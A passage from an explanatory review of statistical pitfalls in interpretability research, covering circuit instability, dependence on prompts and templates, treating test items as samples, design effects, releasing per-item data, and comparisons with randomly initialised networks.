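This result is partly built into the method, because pruning removes edges that have little influence. Parekh therefore also patched the core features on 20 prompts, which moved the output towards the patched-in answer by 19.4 on average. Patching the same number of other features with similar influence moved it by 1.6. The experiments varied the thresholds and not the prompts, so they show that circuits can share a stable core even when their Jaccard index is low, but not that the circuits of Méloux and colleagues do.

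How much unstable edges matter also depends on how researchers use the circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors. When the researchers redrew their examples, the edges had a mean Jaccard index of 0.77 for a circuit related to toxic text and 0.58 for one related to sycophancy. The resulting steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The vectors also had similar effects on the model's behaviour, although the comparison used only two draws. The method averages over all the features in a circuit, so replacing a few makes little difference. A claim that a particular edge carries the name "Mary" depends on that edge, so averaging does not protect it.

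### A bar for stability

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a stable circuit should have a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two 20-edge circuits must share at least 18 edges for their index to exceed 0.8 (18/22 = 0.82, while 17/23 = 0.74). Of the eight bootstrap results in the table, only the one for the single-edge circuit meets the suggested standard.

A threshold like this is useful for reviewers, but a high mean can hide a minority of resamples that produce a different circuit. Suppose that 89 of 100 resamples produce one circuit and the other 11 produce a second circuit with no edges in common with the first. The mean overlap across all 4,950 pairs is still 0.80. Large circuits also overlap more by chance, so the meaning of 0.8 depends on circuit size. Authors could address both problems by publishing the circuit sizes and each edge's inclusion frequency,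 which they can count from the resamples they have already run. A reader could then see, for example, that one edge appears in 99 resamples and another in 55.

Passing the bar would show only that the circuit is stable when the prompts change. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis of the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, including the metric, the ablation and the random sample of prompts. Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

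Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit can't have a Jaccard index above 0.05 with a 200-edge circuit, even if the larger one contains it. So Mahale also turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers dominate and how many components take part. Two combinations led to different claims 73.2% of the time. Standardising the sample of prompts reduced this only to 73.1%, but standardising the metric reduced it to 59.4%. Among circuits of the same size, the claims differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random sets of edges, so the circuits carry some information. But the same circuit could easily be found when the prompts are resampled and still depend on the metric.

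### Reducing the noise in the scores

If the instability comes from noisy averages, using more items should reduce it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports this effect in vision transformers (networks that process images), where the overlap between repeated runs rose steadily with the number of images.

Better scores can help too. Wu and colleagues argue that EAP-IG weights the gradients wrongly, and they propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP) instead. Both methods move from the altered prompt to the original in small steps. For each component of an edge's activation, they calculate:

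EAP-IG score = total change in activation × average gradient

CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient at that step × change in activation during that step)

Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in two steps. It rises by 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 2, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1.0, as if the activation had risen equally in both steps. CEAP gives 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8, because nearly all of the rise happened while the output was responding to it.

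Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a simple sum of branches, CEAP's scoring always ranks the branches by how large an effect patching them has. EAP-IG's scoring doesn't guarantee this.

The stability test used four subsets of 1,000 items, drawn without replacement from about 10,000 per task. Finding a circuit for each subset gave six pairwise overlaps at each circuit size. The test covered the same three kinds of task in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, with each template analysed separately because different templates used different circuits. CEAP's overlaps were equal to or higher than EAP-IG's, and its circuits were about as faithful, so the extra stability didn't come from choosing irrelevant edges.

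This is good evidence that some of the instability came from the scoring method. It's weaker evidence about how much, because the two methods tied in some cases and the six overlaps all come from the same four circuits. The overlaps also can't be compared directly with the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues reported, because they used different data and a different sampling scheme.

Other researchers change how the algorithm selects edges. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use the bootstrap to find edges with consistent scores while building the circuit. Together with two other changes to the selection, this produced more faithful circuits than earlier methods on several tasks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that abstains on borderline components, whereas other methods force a fixed number of components into the circuit. In 40 runs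 on each of 100 classes of images, its circuits were highly stable. In the invented example, a rule of this kind might keep edge P and leave the other four undecided, which would give a smaller circuit that both data sets support.

### When several circuits fit equally well

With enough items, the averages vary little from sample to sample, so a fixed scoring rule returns nearly the same circuit every time. This makes the result reproducible, but another circuit that the rule never selects might explain the behaviour just as well.

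Chen and colleagues searched directly for alternative circuits, which they call sheaves, that can perform the task with every other edge set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, they found two sheaves with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name on 100% of prompts but shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges, an index of 1.9%. More prompts of the same kind would not help a researcher choose between two circuits that both get every answer right.

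The penalty isn't the only reason for the differences. In 20 searches without the penalty, each from a different random starting point, only 20 of the 6,560 edges found appeared in every sheaf. With the penalty, 11 of 7,382 did.

The number of equally good circuits depends on how strictly researchers define a good one. Chen and colleagues checked only whether the right name was more likely than the wrong one, not by how much. They also tried another search method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. The lowest Jaccard index between any two circuits was 0.064 when the method only had to get the task right, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second objective retains edges that have nothing to do with the task. The stricter objective could equally be ruling out circuits that were never close matches to the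 model.

Although the overlaps were low, all 20 sheaves shared 11 edges, which scored over 90% on their own. Three of those edges alone scored 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full network left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, which supports the conclusion that no single edge is indispensable, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. Removing all three from the sheaves found with the penalty left their average accuracy at 52.3%. When the researchers instead banned all three from the search, they found no sheaf that scored above 80% on the full task, although good alternatives existed for each order of the names separately.

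The sheaves also overlapped much more in components than in edges, so they often connected the same parts of the network in different ways. Claims about which attention heads are involved may therefore be safer than claims about how they connect. If a search with an overlap penalty finds a second, equally faithful circuit, authors can still report that the first is sufficient for the task, but they can't call it the network's only mechanism.

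## How the choice of test prompts changes the finding, and why the full set is published

Switching to a different kind of text can change a finding much more than resampling prompts of the same kind. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) discovered this while trying to work out what individual neurons represent. BERT, a Google language model, turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and they treated each position in that list as a neuron. To interpret a neuron, they ran a large collection of sentences through BERT and read the ten that gave the neuron its highest values.

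The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of particular songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a bomber in 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters pulling objects out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each collection showed a clear pattern, and a researcher who had used only one would have had little reason to doubt it.

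To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a top ten or a random ten. Some of the top tens came from random directions, which are random weightings of all 768 neurons.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
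|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random ten | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is poor evidence that the neuron has a special role. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the ten furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the top ten come from a different cluster for each collection.

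Most of the patterns appeared in only one collection, but some neurons seemed to track the same thing in more than one. For each pair of a word and a neuron, the researchers checked whether the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's value rose. This happened for 27.0% of pairs in the novels and 22.7% in one of the Wikipedia collections. It happened in the same direction in both for 5.9% of pairs, about twice the share expected by chance if the two collections were unrelated.

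### The 2026 dispute about neurons

In late 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most single neurons are interpretable. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, labelled a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Much of that evidence came from the image network InceptionV1, in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata blames the network's design. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, where they describe the neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. If they are right, researchers can study neurons directly and may not need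 to train an SAE first.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but asked which prompts and documents the results came from. The post argues that interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so a description that works on ordinary text could fail where people need it most. It suggests testing the descriptions on random words, strings known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, jailbreaks, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to test Goodfire's claim on other text but no evidence that the claim would fail.

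Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire offer stronger evidence than a list of the sentences that most activate each neuron. They trace what neurons do within circuits, include random-direction baselines and test whether their descriptions predict when a neuron will fire. They also sort each neuron's activity into modes and find that most neurons have only one, but this count depends on the text used. For example, their Colorado neuron has a rare second mode for tornadoes, and it would look simpler than it is in a collection of text that hardly mentions tornadoes.

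Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, partly support Goodfire by looking at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two prompts that have almost nothing in common, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron like 221 could therefore have different top sentences in different collections and still have one function. This wouldn't explain why random directions in BERT looked just as meaningful as neurons.

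In another reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single network, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits Goodfire's view that large networks are sparse. But the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold, so there was more to interpret.

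### Circuits that change with the template

Even within one narrow task, the finding can depend on the wording of the prompts. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts written in several templates, found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt separately, and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index. The templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. A circuit found by averaging over all the templates would combine circuits from both groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in the Mary and John task, in the task about years, and in Pythia-160M.

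A circuit found on one prompt may not control a model in the same way on another. Wu and colleagues patched a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on the prompt where they had found it, but it encouraged singular verbs on a different prompt. They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

As a possible remedy, they also tested models trained to have few nonzero weights. Such models have smaller circuits, perhaps because they handle all templates in the same way. Circuits for different templates did overlap more as the number of nonzero weights fell. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose to a comparable level, so the increase may only mean that the models reused the same parts for separate purposes.

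Low overlap alone doesn't prove that two mechanisms differ, since Chen and colleagues found nearly separate circuits for the same prompts. A more direct test is to find a circuit on one kind of prompt and run it on another. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the grammar or the subject matter but keeping the rule for the right answer. One variant of the Mary and John task had three people. They found each circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. A circuit counted as transferring if it did as well on those 200 prompts as the other variant's own circuit, allowing for noise. The table counts pairs of variants across three models.

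| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some circuits were much less faithful on prompts that differed from those used to find them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

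The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for two did not work for three. The harder variant may use everything the easier one does and something more. The seven pairs with no transfer are better evidence of separate mechanisms, but even their circuits had a median Jaccard index of 0.45, compared with about 0.03 for two random circuits of that size. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges, which may include many that the model uses for almost any prompt. That alone could make their circuits overlap more than those of Wu and colleagues.

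Rai and colleagues also tested whether grouping items with similar edge scores would recover the variants without labels. For the seven pairs with no transfer, it mostly did. All of the Mary and John items and 87–99% of the box items landed in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random. A reader with the edge scores for each item could therefore detect a large difference in mechanism that the researchers had missed, but probably not a subtle one.

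### Items as a sample

Psychologists have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and read the nouns faster. If the researchers average over the words and treat only the people as a sample, their test shows that other people would probably read these nouns faster than these verbs. It doesn't show that people read nouns in general faster than verbs, because the 20 nouns might happen to be easy.

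In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark used the name "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for the mistake of generalizing beyond the tested words while treating them as fixed, as if they were the only words of interest. To support a claim about nouns in general, researchers have to treat the tested nouns as random, meaning as a sample from a larger set, and include the variation between nouns in the margin of error.

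Clark's solution combined two statistics. F₁ compares the effect with its variation across people, and F₂ compares it with its variation across words. The combined statistic is:

min F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 10 and F₂ is 2, min F′ is 20/12 = 1.7, lower than either, so an effect that is consistent across people but not across words can't pass. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that F₁ or F₂ alone could produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. At an intended rate of 5%, at least half of such experiments would give a false positive. They also found that min F′ was too cautious when items varied little.

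Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) made the same argument for social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, and recommended a single statistical model that estimates variation both across people and across stimuli. Psychological Statistics' blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* discusses their paper and gives the problem a name that isn't limited to language.

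An interpretability study usually examines one network, so researchers mainly sample test items. The claim "This head raises the logit for the right name by 1.0 on average on these 200 prompts" needs no allowance for sampling, because it covers only the prompts tested. The claim "This head promotes the right name in sentences with two names, one of them repeated" also covers untested sentences, so its standard error has to come from the differences between items. A claim about language models in general would need a sample of models as well. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that the field has no clear account of what a representative sample of models would be, and notes that variation in prompts complicates the question further.

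Clark's critics object that researchers seldom draw items at random. Raaijmakers (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that people often misunderstood the original critique. Schuurman (2011) summarises the point in seminar slides, saying that F₁ is enough if researchers carefully match the items in the two conditions or rotate them so that every item appears in both.

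Activation patching compares each prompt with a matched near-copy of itself, which removes differences between prompts in how strongly the network favours one name to begin with. The size of the effect still varies from one item to the next, and the standard error has to reflect that variation.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) cites Clark and applies the argument to interpretability, but to positions in a text rather than prompts. To measure how much an SAE feature matters, researchers usually switch it off at the token where it is most active and record the change in the output. That token depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting point, so that each feature had a counterpart in the other five. A feature and its counterpart in another SAE were most active at the same token only 13.9% of the time in one model and 11.3% in another, so comparing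 SAEs this way usually meant comparing effects at different tokens.

Noël then calculated how much of the variation in the measurements came from the SAEs disagreeing about particular features. The share was 7.6% in one model and 11.9% in the other when each SAE used its own tokens, but fell to 0.0% and 2.4% when all six used the same tokens. Another reasonable way of choosing the shared tokens gave 6.3% instead of 2.4%, so the size of the drop depends partly on how those tokens are chosen. Differences between tokens for the same feature made up 67.4% of the variation. Noël also withdrew five claims during the project, and reports that explanations that had looked significant on 96 text sequences failed on 384. The same kind of calculation would work for prompts and templates, with templates in place of tokens.

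### How many independent items a set contains

Items from one template tend to give similar results, so 200 of them carry less information than 200 unrelated sentences. The design effect measures how much less. Suppose that each item's effect has variance σ², that each template produces m items, and that any two items from the same template have correlation r. The sum of a template's m effects has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², because every ordered pair of items adds rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the template's average:

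(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the items were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The part in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent items. With 10 templates of 20 items each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 200 items are equivalent to about 30 independent ones.

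| Items | Templates | Items per template | Design effect (r = 0.3) | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 6.7 | 30 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 200 | 60.7 | 33 |
| 200 | 40 | 5 | 2.2 | 91 |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 |

Adding items to the same ten templates hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent items can't exceed 10/0.3, or about 33, however many are added. Writing 40 templates and using each five times triples the information for the same number of runs.

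Correcting for the design effect can change a conclusion. If 200 items have a mean effect of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the ordinary standard error is 0.11, and the mean plus or minus two standard errors runs from 0.19 to 0.61. A design effect of 6.7 multiplies the standard error by √6.7, or about 2.6, so the interval widens to −0.15 to 0.95 and includes zero.

The correction is needed only when a claim extends beyond the templates used. Wang and colleagues' 100,000 prompts all count towards a claim about sentences built from their 15 templates, but for a claim about English sentences of this type, they would be equivalent to about 50 independent items if the correlation were 0.3.

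Researchers can estimate r, the share of the total variance that lies between templates, from only the per-item scores and a template label for each item. The value of r differs between measurements, and it would be high for an edge that matters in one of Wu and colleagues' two groups of templates but not in the other. If r were 1, the 200 items would give only as much information as ten independent items. Ten templates give only a rough estimate of r, and people write templates to suit their purposes rather than drawing them at random, so even an effective sample size of 30 may be too high.

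### What a full release contains

Readers can make these calculations only if authors publish results for each item. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) illustrates the problem when they don't. Parra trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small on either English stories or computer code, and measured how well their activations predicted brain activity in people who were reading or listening. On one set of 243 sentences, the models trained on English scored 0.053 higher than those trained on code (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.060).

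That interval reflects only the variation between training runs. It suggests that newly trained models would show a similar gap on the same 243 sentences, but it gives no margin of error for other sentences. Parra notes that including variation between people and sentences would require results for each person and item, and the scoring software returned only aggregates. The sentences are also grouped into 24 topics. If the correlation within a topic were 0.3, the 243 sentences would provide about as much information as 65 independent ones. The English advantage was absent on two of the four benchmarks, so the choice of test material could matter, although those benchmarks also differed in their participants and in how researchers had recorded the brain activity.

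Parra published enough to recompute every statistic in the paper within minutes. A release can therefore reproduce all the reported numbers and still not support a question that the author couldn't ask. To let readers ask new questions, a release needs these parts:

| Part | Contents | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The exact text the network received, with a template label | Regroup the items and look for errors or duplicates |
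| Counterfactuals | The altered prompt for each item, and the answers compared | Repeat each patch |
| Generator | The code, its version and the random seed | Make new items of the same kind |
| Exclusions | Every dropped item, with the reason | Put the items back and recalculate |
| Scores | The raw measurements for each item | Estimate r, plot the spread and try other averages |

Authors should publish the text as the network received it because software can change a prompt before it reaches the network. One of Parra's benchmarks used long stories, and part of the analysis kept only the first 1,024 tokens. As a result, 411 of the 1,317 inputs were identical to earlier ones. Parra found the problem and declined to interpret the affected result. A reader with only the original stories would have had trouble noticing the duplicates.

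The published test set needs to include the altered (counterfactual) prompts because patching results depend on them as much as on the original prompts. For this reason, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, fixes the counterfactual prompts for every item in advance.

A generator and seed can't replace the list of items. Noël's code drew a random sample of SAE features from a pool, and when the pool changed by a single feature, the same seed produced an almost entirely different sample. One comparison, meant to show the effect of using more text, therefore used two sets that shared only 7 of 240 features. The generator is still useful for checking whether the result holds on items that the authors never saw.

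Researchers often drop prompts that the network gets wrong because they want to explain how it succeeds. This can be reasonable, but it can also change the result. If a head has a mean effect of 1.0 on 160 items the network gets right and no effect on 40 it gets wrong, its mean effect across all 200 is 0.8. Publishing the 40 excluded items lets readers choose the figure that fits their question. It also lets them check the reasons for excluding them, which matters more if researchers dropped items after seeing the results.

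### The case for keeping items private

When many groups try variations of a method and keep whichever scores best on the same public test items, the scores can rise without the method improving on new ones. Mueller and colleagues guard against this by giving each MIB task a public and a private test set. Researchers develop methods on the public items, then submit their circuits through an online interface for scoring on the private ones. For the Mary and John task, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test sets.

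Withholding test items is easier to justify when the aim is to rank methods than when it is to support a claim about a particular network. Future models may train on published prompts, but publication can't change how GPT-2 small processes them, because its weights are already fixed. Authors can still tune their analysis to the test items, and this is harder to detect when the items are private.

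People who rely on scores from a private set can't tell whether a high average comes from a few easy templates, and they can't find faulty items. New names and objects test only one kind of generalisation, and the results of Wu and colleagues suggest that new templates would often be a harder test. The organisers could reduce these problems by publishing the score for each private item with a template label but no text, and by releasing the old items whenever they replace the set.

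MIB publishes its training, validation and public test items, along with their counterfactuals. A researcher can report per-item results on the public set, where anyone can check them, and use the score on the private test set to show that the method wasn't tuned to the public items. Researchers who study jailbreaks may have a different reason to withhold prompts, which is that the prompts could cause harm. They could give reviewers the full text and publish the labels, exclusions and scores.

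## Comparing a trained network with randomly initialised ones

A finding can hold on every published test item without reflecting anything the network has learned, because the method might return the same finding for a randomly initialised network. Neuroscientists demonstrated a similar problem in 2009, when they scanned a dead salmon and a standard analysis showed apparent brain activity.

### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

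In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which detects brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) for a change in signal while the photographs were showing. Sixteen voxels showed a significant change at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

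A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. At a threshold of 0.001, about 8 of 8,064 voxels should pass by chance. Bennett and colleagues also smoothed the scans, which makes neighbouring voxels vary together, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like brain regions.

The simplest correction for multiple comparisons, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, each voxel would need p < 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues applied two other corrections, and no voxel passed either, even at a threshold of 0.25. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

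Correction also hides real effects that are too weak to pass the threshold. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) recommend that brain images show results below it in fainter colours instead of leaving them out.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged each layer's activations over the sentence. They then took the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, and correlated each one with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some of the correlations had p < 0.05. If there were 200 such tests, about ten would reach that threshold by chance, and according to the paper, these correlations would not be expected to survive a correction for multiple testing.

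A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment with some success on sentences outside its training set. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove this kind of result. A random network still gives each word its own consistent starting activations, so a sentence with "awful" produces different activations from one with "superb". The probe can learn from the labels which differences go with which sentiment. It is using real information in the activations that BERT's training did not put there.

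To separate what training adds, the researchers compared probes on trained networks with probes on 100 randomised copies.

| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Randomised copies | Trained layers that beat the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | BERT | All weights random | None |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | All weights random | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | Embeddings kept, other layers random | Final layers |

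In the sentiment experiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomly initialised copies. This is only weak evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because its advantage over the copies grew in the later layers. The probes may also have been too noisy to show a real difference, since each had 768 inputs but only 900 training sentences.

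### Earlier tests on saliency maps and probes

Researchers had used randomised networks to test interpretability methods well before this. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied maps that highlight the pixels thought to matter most for an image classifier's answer. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, working from the output layer back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled training labels.

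Guided Backpropagation maps did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no classifier. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change. For some other methods, the result depended on the measure of similarity. In the Integrated Gradients maps, a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But when the measure included the sign of each pixel's importance, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

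Later work questioned whether failing the test shows that a method is faulty. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. The researchers built images containing two objects and trained one model to name the first object and another to name the second. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained models looked different from its maps for a random model. If an image contains only one object, a map that follows the model and a map that traces outlines may look alike, so the original test could have failed a method that does respond to the model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised.

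For probes, the main worry was that a powerful enough probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by changing the labels and keeping the network. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random part-of-speech tag, and every occurrence of the word keeps that tag. The tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo, a language model from 2018:

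| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read word identity more easily from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

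That explanation points to a weakness of control tasks. Word identity determines their random tags, and most language models represent word identity well, so a high score on the control task may come from the representation and not only from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It was the worst probe in the study by selectivity but the best by the study's other tests. Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends them.

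### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Unlike a probe, an SAE learns features without labels. Researchers often judge these features by asking a language model to describe each one and then scoring the description. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether those scores would be lower for an untrained network. They trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

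| Version | Embeddings (each token's starting vector) | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, matched in the same way | Random, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

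They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, generated a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

The scores for the trained and randomised versions were much closer to each other than to those of the noise control. Measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar. Another common measure compares the network's prediction error when it uses the original activations with its error when it uses the SAE's reconstruction. This measure was not useful for the random versions, because a random network predicts text badly in both cases.

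The description scores also did not distinguish a poor SAE from better ones. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with a very small dictionary that allowed only four active features at a time. It reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the other SAEs, but its features received similar scores.

What did separate the networks was how many different tokens activated each feature. In a fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B, the top examples for one feature were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The feature simply responded to the token "Stark", although its automatic description was about entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If a share pᵢ of a feature's total activation falls on token i, then:

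entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The "Stark" feature has an entropy of 0 on those examples, while a feature divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the randomised ones, so the randomised networks' features mostly detected single tokens at every depth.

Entropy was highest in the noise control, where the features were hardest to describe, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. Plotting each feature's entropy against its description score showed that, in the randomised networks, features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. The trained network also had features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. This group was not visible in the average score. Heap and colleagues therefore accept that SAEs on trained networks may still find something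 of interest, but conclude that a high average score is not enough to show it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applies a related test to the SAE itself by fixing parts of it at random values.

### The test step by step

Researchers can turn a comparison with random networks into a formal test, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out for any interpretability method:

1. Choose a statistic, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences, that has a meaningful value for a random network too.
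2. Make B null networks, each with a new random draw.
3. Run the whole analysis on every null network, including any training of probes or SAEs.
4. Count the null networks that score at least as high as the real one, and calculate:

p = (1 + number of null networks at least as extreme) / (B + 1)

With 99 null networks, of which three match or beat the real one, p = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04.

The added 1 counts the real network. If training made no difference to the statistic, the real network would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 networks, so its chance of ranking in the top four would be 4/100. Without the added 1, a real network that ranked above every null network would get p = 0, which no finite number of null networks can justify. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or 0.048 for 20 null networks and 0.01 for 99.

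The third step has to include every choice the researchers made after looking at the data. Suppose they try 12 layers and report the best one. If the layers were independent and there were no real effect, the chance that at least one would reach p ≤ 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The researchers can remove this advantage by also taking the best of the 12 layers in each null network, so that the trained and null scores are both the best of 12.

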